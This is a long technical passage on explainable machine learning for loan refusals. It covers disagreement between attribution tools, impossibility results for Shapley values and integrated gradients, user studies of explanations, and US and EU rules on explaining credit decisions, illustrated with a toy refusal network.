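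The tests disagree on the refusal network even though every number is exact, so unreliable measurement cannot explain those results. But Shanklin and colleagues' argument does not show that most disagreements in practice have the same cause as this one. Two runs of the same test on photographs may disagree when the test uses random patches and a few hundred samples. Shanklin and colleagues also leave open whether some choices, such as the value that replaces a deleted input, are part of the claim or details of how to measure it.

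A tester can separate the two problems by keeping all three components fixed and repeating the test with new random samples. If the ranking of two explanations keeps changing, the test is too noisy to rank them, and more samples may help. If the ranking stays the same across repeats but a different test reverses it, more samples will not resolve the disagreement, because the two tests check different claims.

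There are so many measures that testers can easily choose one that makes their tool look good. Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 362 publications and sorted their measures into 41 groups. They classify the groups by the type of explanation, by how much context the evaluation takes into account, and by seven desirable qualities, including fidelity and continuity. Continuity requires similar inputs to have similar explanations. If a tool gave every applicant the same explanation, it would have perfect continuity, but applicants would learn nothing about their own cases. Choosing among measures of fidelity can also mislead. If two explanations are equally good, each can be expected to win about five of ten unrelated tests, so a tester could report only the tests that a favourite won. Testers should therefore write down the claim and choose the tests before they see any results.

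### A minimum set of checks

The written claim should state which output the explanation is about, what baseline it uses and what each number predicts. A tester can then run the following checks in order, starting with the one that takes the least work.

| Check | What failure looks like | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise the model's parameters and keep the signs of the attributions | The explanation hardly changes, although the outputs do | The image contains only one object, or the lower layers already ignore everything else |
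| Remove the top inputs, then keep only the top inputs, and compare both with random choices of the same size | The score responds no more than it does for random choices | Another input has the same effect as a removed one |
| Repeat with a different replacement value and new samples | Two explanations change places | Too few samples |
| Predict the effect of removing single inputs and groups, then remove them | The predictions are far from the actual changes | The inputs interact, so no list of separate contributions could be right |
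| Plant a cue in a copy of the model, and train another copy without it | The explanation misses the cue, or shows it for both copies | The first copy never learned to use the cue |

An outside auditor who can only submit cases and see scores can run the middle three checks. Randomising the parameters requires access to the model's internals, and planting a cue also requires training data and the means to train new models.

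For a refused applicant, the most important check is removing inputs in groups. If the bank removed only one input at a time, the gradient's predictions would all be correct, and the bank might tell applicant (1,1,1) that her short credit history mattered most. Removing the missed payment and the debt together would show that this is misleading, because her score falls by 1.0 while the gradient predicts no change.

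## Why explanation tools disagree and what theory rules out

Suppose a developer at the bank uses two tools to explain why the bank refused applicant (1,1,1). The gradient ranks the applicant's short credit history first and the Shapley values rank it last, so the developer has to decide which list to report. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies about such conflicts. Twenty-two said they almost always ran several tools on the same output, and 21 said they had often got conflicting explanations.

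Nearly all of them (24) thought the numbers from different tools could not be compared directly. They looked at whether two explanations had the same top inputs, in the same order and with the same signs, and whether both put particular inputs, such as salary and credit score, in the same order. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. Four calculate the share of the top k inputs that two explanations have in common, with or without requiring ranks or signs to match. The other two compare the order of a chosen set of inputs.

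They then compared six tools: LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of a case. These are some of the results for neural networks.

| Data | Tools compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS defendants, 7 inputs | All 15 pairs | 10 pairs had negative rank correlations for several defendants |
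| News articles, top 11 words | Most pairs | Fewer than 10% of the top words had the same rank |
| Photographs, divided into regions | LIME and KernelSHAP | Rank correlation of 0.90 |
| Photographs, single pixels | Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad | Rank correlation of 0.001 |

In a separate study, 25 researchers and engineers looked at pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and said which they would rely on when the two disagreed. They chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time and the gradient multiplied by the input 7%. A third of their reasons concerned a tool's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition, but neither kind of reason shows which explanation is right about the network.

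The paper also reports that 86% of responses about everyday work described arbitrary rules or no way of resolving conflicts. That figure comes from only 14 people who had faced the problem at work. Seven used personal rules such as picking a favourite tool, five had no method, and two suggested measuring fidelity.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Two tools can disagree because they answer different questions, because they estimate the same quantity with error, or because someone gave them different settings. A developer can separate these causes in four steps:

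1. Run each tool several times with new random seeds. If one tool's results vary as much as the two tools differ, it needs more samples.
2. Make both tools explain the same output against the same baseline.
3. Compare each tool with an exact calculation, if necessary on a smaller model.
4. If the tools still disagree, treat them as answering different questions, and choose the one whose question matters for the purpose.

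Estimating the Shapley value of the missed payment shows why the first step is useful. Each random order of the inputs gives 0 or 1, and the true average is 0.5. With 10 orders the typical error is about 0.16, so one run could easily give 0.4 and the next 0.7. The error falls to about 0.016 with 1,000 orders.

Running a tool again does not reveal an error that is the same every time, but adding up its results can. If a developer computes integrated gradients for applicant (1,1,1) at only one point, halfway from (0,0,0), the result is always (0, 0, 0.3). These numbers add up to 0.3 instead of 1.3, which shows that the calculation needs more points. Totals can also show that two runs used different settings, as with the two sets of Shapley values that added up to 1.3 and 0.8 because their backgrounds differed.

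For the COMPAS network, Krishna and colleagues could run all 128 coalitions of the seven inputs, so the KernelSHAP values had no error from sampling coalitions. They also increased the number of samples for the other tools until the results stopped changing much. Sampling error therefore explains little of the disagreement on the COMPAS data.

Approximation error can matter more in other settings. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) compared the standard SHAP software with exact Shapley values in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, using 3,200 cases with 6 to 10 yes-or-no inputs. They gave the software uniformly sampled data to match the assumptions of the exact calculation. The software ranked all the inputs correctly in only 3.5% of cases, but it put at most eight pairs in the wrong order in 70% of cases. This count treats all ordering errors equally, even those between inputs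 with nearly equal Shapley values. Lamens and Bajorath's comparison of Shapley programs could not separate error from differences in what the programs computed.

*GRANITE* (2026) extends this work by defining disagreement more narrowly. It compares two explanations only if they describe the same kind of behaviour and either both score single inputs or both score groups. The remaining disagreement comes from how tools fill in missing inputs or treat joint effects. An input with a straight-line effect can still get different values if it is correlated with other inputs.

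*GRANITE* also looks for regions where explanations agree. In the refusal network, applicants with a missed payment form such a region, because their score is always 1 + 0.3·x3. With baseline (1,0,0), the gradient, single deletions and Shapley values all give (0, 0, 0.3) for applicant (1,1,1). This shared result still omits the two problems that led to her refusal.

*XALIGN* (2026) argues that disagreement can be informative. In a model that adds up separate effects, an input's Shapley value equals the effect of deleting it. The missed payment has a Shapley value of 0.5, but deleting it has an effect of 0, so the developer can infer that its effect depends on another input.

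*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes training models so that explanation tools agree, with an adjustable amount of disagreement. This could make a new model easier to explain, but the tools would then agree partly because of the training, and they could still agree on an explanation that omits what the user needs.

### When the models differ as well

Some explanations disagree because they describe different models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) studies this by applying SHAP to different models that make the same predictions. For example, with (0,0,0) as the baseline, the exact Shapley values for applicant (1,1,1) are (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) for the refusal network and (0.81, 0.81, 0.10) for the support vector machine. Each list is correct for its model, so changing the tool would not remove the difference.

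Retraining can have the same effect. Suppose that missed payments and high debt nearly always occur together in the bank's records. One training run may produce a model that relies mostly on missed payments, and another may produce an equally accurate model that relies mostly on debt. Any fixed ranking of the two inputs would be wrong about one of these models. The bank must therefore accept that error, let the ranking change with the model, or leave the two inputs unranked.

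*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a general result of this kind in four lines and includes a computer-checked version. The proof assumes only the Rashomon property, meaning that there are equally good models that work differently. The result limits what a bank can say about all the models it might have trained, but it does not rule out a faithful ranking for the one model that made a decision.

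### Eight tools as local approximations

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight common tools share LIME's basic method. Each finds the weighted sum g that best matches the model on altered versions of a case. The tools differ in which altered versions they use and in whether g must match the model's scores or its slopes.

| Tool | Altered versions of the case | What g must match |
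|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Tiny random changes to the inputs | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Larger random changes to the inputs | Slopes |
| Integrated gradients | All inputs scaled down together towards 0 | Slopes |
| LIME | Some inputs switched off, with closer copies counting more | Scores |
| KernelSHAP | Some inputs switched off, with Shapley weights | Scores |
| Occlusion | Inputs tested one at a time | Scores |

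The other two are the gradient multiplied by the input and C-LIME, a version of LIME that uses small random changes. Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and guided backpropagation do not fit this description.

Two explanation methods can disagree even on a simple weighted sum, and even when both are exact. Suppose the score is 2a + b and a case has a = 1 and b = 3. The gradient gives the weights, (2, 1), and ranks a first. Integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 give the contributions, (2, 3), and rank b first. This helps explain why, in the COMPAS results, the plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed closely with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other.

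Han and colleagues recommend choosing a tool that would return the model's own weights if the model were a weighted sum. This favours the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME for continuous inputs, and LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion for yes-or-no inputs. They also point out that switching a continuous input on and off can miss its effect completely, because a score that rises and falls like a wave may be the same at both ends. Contributions are still the right measure for someone who wants to know how much b added to the score, which is 3 even though b's weight is 1.

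They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the largest error of the best available simple model over all inputs. Then any simple explanation, however accurate in one neighbourhood, has an error of at least d in some other neighbourhood. When weighted sums are used to explain the refusal network, d is 0.25. LIME's narrow fit, 1 + 0.3·x3, matches the network exactly for applicant (1,1,1) and her three nearest neighbours but is wrong by 1 for applicants with neither a missed payment nor high debt. More computing cannot remove this error, but a different kind of explanation can. A decision tree with two tests reproduces all the network's decisions.

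Han and colleagues illustrated the theorem by explaining 100 predictions of life expectancy and testing the explanations by changing inputs. When they set inputs to 0, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input did best. When they added small random noise, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best, so a developer's choice of test partly determines which method does best.

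### When attributions are no better than guessing

People often read an attribution as a prediction about nearby cases. If debt has a positive attribution, they expect less debt to lower the refusal score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such predictions can be no better than guessing for any method that is both complete and linear. A complete method satisfies the efficiency axiom, so its attributions add up to the whole difference from the baseline. A linear method scores each input separately when the model is a sum of one-input functions. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

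The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around the case's value, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest.
- The possible models include ones that behave in any of the ways being compared near the case and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

Suppose a user wants to tell models whose score rises with debt near this applicant from models whose score falls. The user sees only the attribution. Sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which the user's rule is sure to be right about each kind of model, even in the worst case. The theorem states that

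specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If the rule is guaranteed to be right at least 90% of the time about one kind, it can be guaranteed to be right no more than 10% of the time about the other. A user could do as well by ignoring the model and guessing at random.

Two models with debt as their only input show why. Let the baseline debt be 0 and the applicant's debt be 5. In model A, the score rises steadily from 0 to 1 at a debt of 5 and keeps rising. In model B, it rises from 0 to 2 at a debt of 4, drops to 1 at 5 and keeps falling. Completeness gives debt an attribution of 1 in both models because the applicant's score is 1 higher than the baseline score in each. Yet slightly less debt would lower the applicant's score in model A and raise it in model B.

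One can produce any attribution by bending the curve far from the applicant, without changing it near her. Linearity extends this argument to models with many inputs, because one can build a model in which debt has its own separate function.

This is a worst-case result, so it does not show that attributions usually mislead. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied the average case, and proved that for one family of simple curves the attribution has the opposite sign to the slope between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could show if raising an input would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did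 much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to chance on the images. The image tests concerned single pixels, which may be harder to judge than whole objects.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that made this mistake. The study took Shapley values near 0 to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival, but a value near 0 can also mean that positive and negative effects cancel out.

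There are several ways around the theorem. For a small enough change, the gradient gives the correct answer because it measures the local slope. If the model is known to be linear, all the common methods recover its behaviour. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) notes that much of the literature assumes, usually without discussion, that an explanation should give people information about the model beyond its prediction. For Shapley values and integrated gradients, the theorem shows that this requires some further knowledge of the model.

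A user can also define the task and query the model directly. To check whether an input matters within a distance δ, Bilodeau and colleagues try n random values of it and see whether the output changes. If the input has no effect there, the test never raises a false alarm. If the input can change the output by at least ε, and L is the steepest the model can be, they put the chance of detecting the effect at

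1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries give a 92% chance. The number of queries needed grows exponentially when inputs have to change together. In one example with ten inputs, a chance of over 90% takes about 20,000 queries, which a bank could run but a refused applicant could not.

### How an irrelevant input can rank above a relevant one

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem concerns changes near a case. Huang and Marques-Silva object to Shapley values on logical grounds. They call an input relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason for that decision. They argue that an input should score 0 if and only if it is irrelevant, and show that exact Shapley values can give relevant inputs 0 and irrelevant inputs nonzero scores.

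One of their examples can be adapted into a lending rule. A bank refuses existing customers with high debt and new customers with a short credit history. An existing customer with low debt and a short history applies, and the bank approves her. The only sufficient reason for the approval is that she is an existing customer with low debt, so her short history is irrelevant.

If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the Shapley values for refusal are −0.25 for being an existing customer, −0.375 for low debt and +0.125 for the short history. The value for the short history is positive because the bank refuses half of all applicants but three-quarters of those with a short history. Adding her history to the calculation before her customer status always raises the expected chance of refusal.

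The irrelevant input ranks last here, but it can rank above a relevant one. Suppose only one applicant in ten has high debt, while the other inputs keep the same frequencies and all three are independent. Low debt then gets −0.075, while short history, the irrelevant input, still gets +0.125, which is larger in magnitude. Huang and Marques-Silva found such reversals in functions of four inputs with all cases equally common. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that they can occur with any number of inputs. These results do not show how often trained models behave this way.

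Whether this is a flaw depends on what "influence" means. Huang and Marques-Silva quote earlier researchers who promised that an input with no influence on a prediction would get 0. The dummy axiom guarantees a 0 only if the input never changes the output for anyone, and a short history does affect new customers. The number is therefore correct as a measure of average changes in the expected decision, but it is misleading if the bank presents it as a reason for approving or refusing this customer.

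The refusal network produces a similar conflict when half the background is (0,0,0) and half is (1,1,0). The values are then (0.25, 0.25, 0.3), so short history ranks first even though it belongs to no sufficient reason for the refusal. Explaining the decision instead of the score solves the problem here, but not for the lending rule, whose values already explain the decision. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) likewise finds that the problem remains if one records only whether the decision stays the same.

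### Repairing the Shapley values

*The Explanation Game* (2025) argues that the problem comes solely from the value function, the rule that gives each coalition its worth. It replaces the average output with a value function based on sufficient reasons, in which a coalition is worth 1 if fixing its inputs guarantees the decision and 0 otherwise. For the existing customer, only coalitions containing both her customer status and her low debt are worth 1, so the new values are (0.5, 0.5, 0).

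*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) sets out properties that such a value function should have. An input should get a score of 0 exactly when it is irrelevant, and the method should work when the possible outputs are non-numeric, such as the names of diseases.

The repair removes credit for irrelevant inputs but still leaves out how the relevant ones combine. For applicant (1,1,1), the refusal network also gets scores of (0.5, 0.5, 0), because either problem is enough for refusal. A bank that refuses only people with both problems gets the same scores. She must fix both problems to be accepted at the first bank, but only one at the second. The sufficient reasons show this difference, so reducing them to scores loses information she needs.

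The repaired values can also take much longer to compute. Deciding whether an input is relevant is NP-complete for some Boolean circuits on which ordinary Shapley values are quick to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva therefore argue that no fast method can compute values that respect relevance for all such circuits unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

For models that output a score, *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) defines relevance by treating two outputs as the same if they are close enough. The threshold for "close enough" is another setting that can change which features count as relevant. With a threshold of 0.5, short history is irrelevant to applicant (1,1,1)'s score of 1.3, but with a threshold of 0.1, every sufficient reason includes it.

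### When the provider chooses the explanation

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), by Bordt and colleagues, argues that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable when the provider and the recipient have opposing interests. A developer looking for a fault wants the most useful explanation, but a bank that expects a complaint may prefer the one that is hardest to challenge. No explanation is uniquely correct, even given only the information available to the model, so a provider can select one that the recipient cannot contest without having to target a particular explanation method.

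The refusal network shows how much choice a provider has in explaining a decision. The bank could tell applicant (1,1,1) that her short credit history was the largest factor, and support this with an exact calculation from a standard tool. She could confirm that her history is short and would have no grounds for complaint, while an error in the bank's record of her missed payment might go unnoticed. A provider can also choose among counterfactuals when several are valid, a problem that *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studies.

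The bank has less freedom if it must fix the output, baseline and tool before it sees any cases, and publish them with the results. It could still choose settings that suit it across all its cases. An outside auditor who can query the model can check for this by changing the settings and testing whether the reasons the bank leaves out would have altered its decisions. An applicant who receives only a finished explanation cannot tell whether the bank chose it for her benefit or its own. Some explanations are deliberately misleading, which is worse than being selective.

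## Giving the explanation to the people who will use it

An explanation can be faithful to the model and honestly chosen, and still not help the person who receives it. Few teams check whether it helps. Only four of the 34 people Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed had run a study with users.

### Trust, agreement and correct decisions

User studies measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. Trust is people's confidence in a model, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Agreement is how often people's decisions match the model's output. Decision accuracy is how often people decide correctly, and it can fall while trust and agreement rise.

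Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. Without explanations, its users follow it on 70 of those 80 cases and on 12 of the 20 where it is wrong, so they decide 78 cases correctly. With explanations, they follow it on 78 of the 80 and 18 of the 20. Agreement rises from 82 cases to 96, but correct decisions rise only from 78 to 80. If the model were right on only 50 cases and people followed its right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, explanations would reduce their correct decisions from about 64 to 54. When an explanation only makes people more willing to follow a model, whether it helps or harms their decisions therefore depends on how often the model is right.

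In 2025, Zahra Atf and Peter Lewis published a meta-analysis of 90 studies on explainability and trust, and found a statistically significant but moderate positive correlation between the two. This suggests that explanations tend to make people trust a model somewhat more, but it doesn't show that the model is trustworthy.

### Experiments in which explanations did little good

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) tested whether people make better use of a model they can read. In experiments with 3,800 online participants, people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions, and the model used either two inputs or eight. The predictions were the same in every version.

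People who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at working out what it would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. People who saw a model's weights were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, such as an inflated price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected information overload. The weights described the model exactly, so a more faithful explanation could not have solved this problem.

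Specialists can misread explanations too. Kaur and colleagues (2020) planted common faults in a dataset, watched 11 data scientists look for them, and then surveyed 197 more. Participants used either the standard SHAP software or a readable model that adds up one curve per input. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Some believed a tool's output because the tool was well known. The study had no comparison group working without a tool, so it shows how people misuse explanations but not whether they would have found more faults without them.

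Jabbour and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised study of 457 hospital clinicians in the US. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They saw two cases without a model, then six with a model's predictions. In three of those six, the predictions came from a deliberately biased model, which might, for example, diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see the predictions alone or with heat maps of the X-rays. Without a model, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%.

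| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heat maps were meant to show clinicians when the model was relying on something irrelevant. They recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased model, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. That range includes both no benefit and recovery of more than half the loss. The result fits the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, in which people given explanations still did not find spurious cues they had not been warned about.

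### When explanations helped

Heat maps did help in two experiments by Senoner and colleagues (2024). In the first, 48 workers at an electronics factory inspected pictures of products for defects. In the second, 113 radiologists looked for lesions in chest X-rays. Everyone saw a model's predictions, and some also saw heat maps of the suspicious areas. The heat maps improved performance by 7.7 percentage points in the factory (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and by 4.7 points among the radiologists (1.1 to 8.3).

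Jabbour and colleagues and Senoner and colleagues both gave clinicians heat maps of chest X-rays, so the type of explanation cannot account for their different results. Senoner's radiologists were looking for something visible and could check whether the highlighted spot was a lesion. Jabbour's hospital clinicians had to combine an X-ray with symptoms and laboratory results, and no single spot could confirm that heart failure was the cause. They were also less specialised in reading X-rays, and half of the predictions they were shown came from a biased model. We cannot tell from these two studies how much each difference contributed.

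Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested more directly whether ease of checking matters, in five experiments where 731 people solved mazes with a model's help. They varied how hard the mazes were and how easily the explanation let people check the suggested exit. Explanations reduced reliance on the model's wrong answers when they made checking much easier than solving the maze unaided. A loan officer can easily check "the application lists a missed payment in March" against the bank's records, but has no easy way to check "missed payment: 0.5".

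A 2025 study by Chanda and colleagues found a smaller benefit. Seventy-six dermatologists diagnosed 16 images of moles and melanomas with help from a system that named and located features dermatologists look for. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles, was 2.8 percentage points higher than with a system that gave no explanations. An earlier study by the same group, with 116 clinicians, had found that such explanations increased confidence and trust but did not make diagnoses more accurate than predictions alone did. The benefit is probably small, and a bank should not assume it carries over to lending.

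In most of these studies, people used a model's prediction to make their own decision. A refused loan applicant receives a decision already made, so a bank should test whether its notice helps her spot an error or work out what to change. It could give two versions of a notice to different people and ask, "Would this applicant have got the loan if she had only cleared her missed payment?" Asking whether they found the notice clear would not test whether they could use it. If 40% of 200 readers answered correctly with one version and 55% of another 200 with the other, the difference would be about three times its standard error.

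### What US lenders must tell a refused applicant

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to state its principal reasons in an adverse action notice or tell the applicant that she may ask for them. The lender cannot give "you failed to reach a qualifying score" as a reason, according to the regulation as quoted in a post on BankersOnline.

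According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored, and it may not leave out any principal reason. No fixed number of reasons is required, but giving more than four is unlikely to help. The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable without "too short".

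The reasons must also come from the part of the process that led to the refusal. If an application passes the scoring model and a loan officer then rejects it, the reasons must relate to what the officer reviewed, not to how the model scored the application. The bank cannot simply copy the factors that a credit bureau supplied with a credit score, because those explain the score and not the bank's refusal.

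In 2022, the bureau issued a circular saying that these duties apply in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. A second circular, in 2023, covered the use of sample forms. The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* reports that the bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but both circulars remain on the withdrawn list. The Act, the regulation's notice requirement and the official interpretation are still in force, so a bank that uses a neural network still has to give accurate reasons.

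A rule published in April 2026 changed a different part of Regulation B by removing the effects test, under which a neutral criterion could count as discrimination because of its results (National Law Review, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*). Lenders still may not treat people differently because of characteristics such as race, or design neutral criteria to stand in for those characteristics. Notices are partly meant to discourage such discrimination, but a notice that does not give the model's real reasons could hide it behind an innocent one.

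### How one bank proposed to choose the reasons

The legal rules say that the reasons must be accurate, but not how to find them inside a complex model. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed a procedure for Wells Fargo, where they worked, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure works as follows:

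1. Group related inputs into factors that can be named in a notice, such as several measures of credit history.
2. Choose an approved applicant, real or constructed, as the baseline.
3. Use Shapley values to divide the difference between the two applicants' scores among the factors. The score is the log-odds of default, the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment.
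4. Name the factors with the largest values.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* addresses which of these choices the law supports. It first shows that step 4 is equivalent to choosing the notice whose named factors have the highest average Shapley value. It then examines the baseline and the treatment of joint effects.

The law's official interpretation accepts, as one method, a baseline of people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. This baseline also suits the notice's purpose, because it shows where the applicant fell short of approval. Nair and colleagues allow such a baseline, but their example uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every input. Comparing an applicant with such a strong profile can make a factor look like a serious shortcoming even though many approved applicants share it.

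The law gives less guidance on joint effects. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to the log-odds, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving 2 to credit history and 2 to credit use, so a notice limited to two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either late payments or inquiries would.

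Suppose the bank approves people whose log-odds are less than 6 above the baseline. This applicant is 9.5 above it. Correcting the late payments would bring her to 6.5 and correcting the inquiries would bring her to 7, so neither is enough alone. Correcting the credit use would bring her to 5.5 and get her the loan. If the credit use figure were a clerical error, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

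If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, as in the refusal network, correcting one alone changes nothing, so ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would give both 0. Shanklin and colleagues do not conclude that banks should use this ranking, and they leave open how to treat joint effects. A bank that uses Shapley values therefore has to justify treating the factor with the largest share of the score as a principal reason.

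Grouping inputs in step 1 can also change the ranking. Suppose a penalty of 1.2 applies only when an applicant has a high card balance, a low card limit and a short history. If the bank treats the three inputs separately, each gets 0.4. If it combines balance and limit into one factor, card use, then card use and history get 0.6 each. Short history moves from below to above another factor worth 0.5, although the model is unchanged. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) warns that the values for single inputs cannot in general be added up to get the value for a group, and that a group's value does not identify which input to name. A large value for card use could come from a high balance or a low limit, which call for different action.

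### Which reasons the applicant should get

For applicant (1,1,1), the bank should name the missed payment and the high debt. The approved applicant nearest the threshold of 0.5 is (0,0,1), with a score of 0.3. The Shapley values against that baseline are (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the procedure correctly gives those two reasons.

The official interpretation also allows a comparison with the average of all applicants, but this can produce the wrong reasons when a bank adapts it to Shapley values. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the values are 0.15 for short history and 0.125 each for the missed payment and the debt. A notice with two reasons would therefore name short history and omit either the missed payment or the debt. The interpretation describes this comparison for scores that applicants receive on each factor, so a bank should not assume that it covers a network with joint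 effects. The bank can again avoid the error by dividing the decision instead of the score.

A notice that gave only one reason would mislead her in the same way as an anchor that includes only one of her two problems. This can also happen with a readable model. The three-rule list produces a refusal at its first rule and never reaches the second, so a bank that reported only the rule that applied would mention the missed payment and omit the debt.

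US law does not require the bank to explain how the two reasons combine, but adding this sentence would help her more than any set of numbers: "You would have needed both low debt and no missed payments to be approved." The notice should leave out short history because it never changes this network's decision.

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor.

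The Court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The formula for the refusal network would therefore fail this test for most applicants, even though it describes the model exactly.

The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual, but the choice of changes matters. For applicant (1,1,1), the bank has to report the effect of removing the missed payment and the debt together, because no single change would have got her the loan.

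A company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much she may see. The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes them as still under negotiation.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and that person considers the effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that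 the list of high-risk uses includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness.

Article 86 can apply even if a person makes the final decision, whereas the GDPR right described above concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Under Article 86, a bank whose loan officer considers a model's score alongside other documents would have to explain what part the score played in the decision, which a list of Shapley values would not show.

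The amendments of July 2026 made it less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The amended *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date but postpones the rules that classify the listed uses as high-risk, and most of the duties attached to them, until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a chapter that was not postponed. One can therefore argue that the right already applies, because Article 86 refers directly to the list of uses, or that it has no effect until December 2027, because no system on the list is legally high-risk before the classification rules apply. A bank would be safer answering requests now, especially since the GDPR may require an explanation anyway.

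### What an explanation report should state

The applicant needs a few sentences, but an auditor or a developer needs enough detail to repeat the work. For applicant (1,1,1), a report could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Refusal network, version 1, with a refusal threshold of 0.5 and the date of the decision |
| Question answered | Which changes to her inputs would have led to approval? |
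| Tool and settings | A search of all eight possible inputs, with no sampling |
| Baseline | None for the counterfactual, and approved applicant (0,0,1) for ranking the reasons |
| Tests run | Removed every combination of her three problems. The network approved her only when both the missed payment and the debt were gone |
| Known failures | A retrained model may decide differently, and the search cannot show whether the bank's records about her are correct |

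For a larger model, the settings should include the number of samples, the random seed, the background cases and the values that replaced missing inputs. The report should specify whether the explanation's numbers break down a score, a probability or a decision. It should also include the tests that the explanation failed and any other tools that gave a different ranking.

The AI Act's documentation requirements for high-risk systems, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, overlap with this list. They include the system's version, its known limitations, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. But they cover the system as a whole, so a bank could meet them without recording which baseline it used to explain a particular refusal.

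The bank also has to keep the model that made the decision and the applicant's inputs it used. Regulation B generally requires US lenders to keep records of consumer applications for 25 months after notifying the applicant, and a bank may retrain its model several times in that period. If the bank keeps only the latest version, nobody can rerun the decision to check the reasons it gave the applicant.
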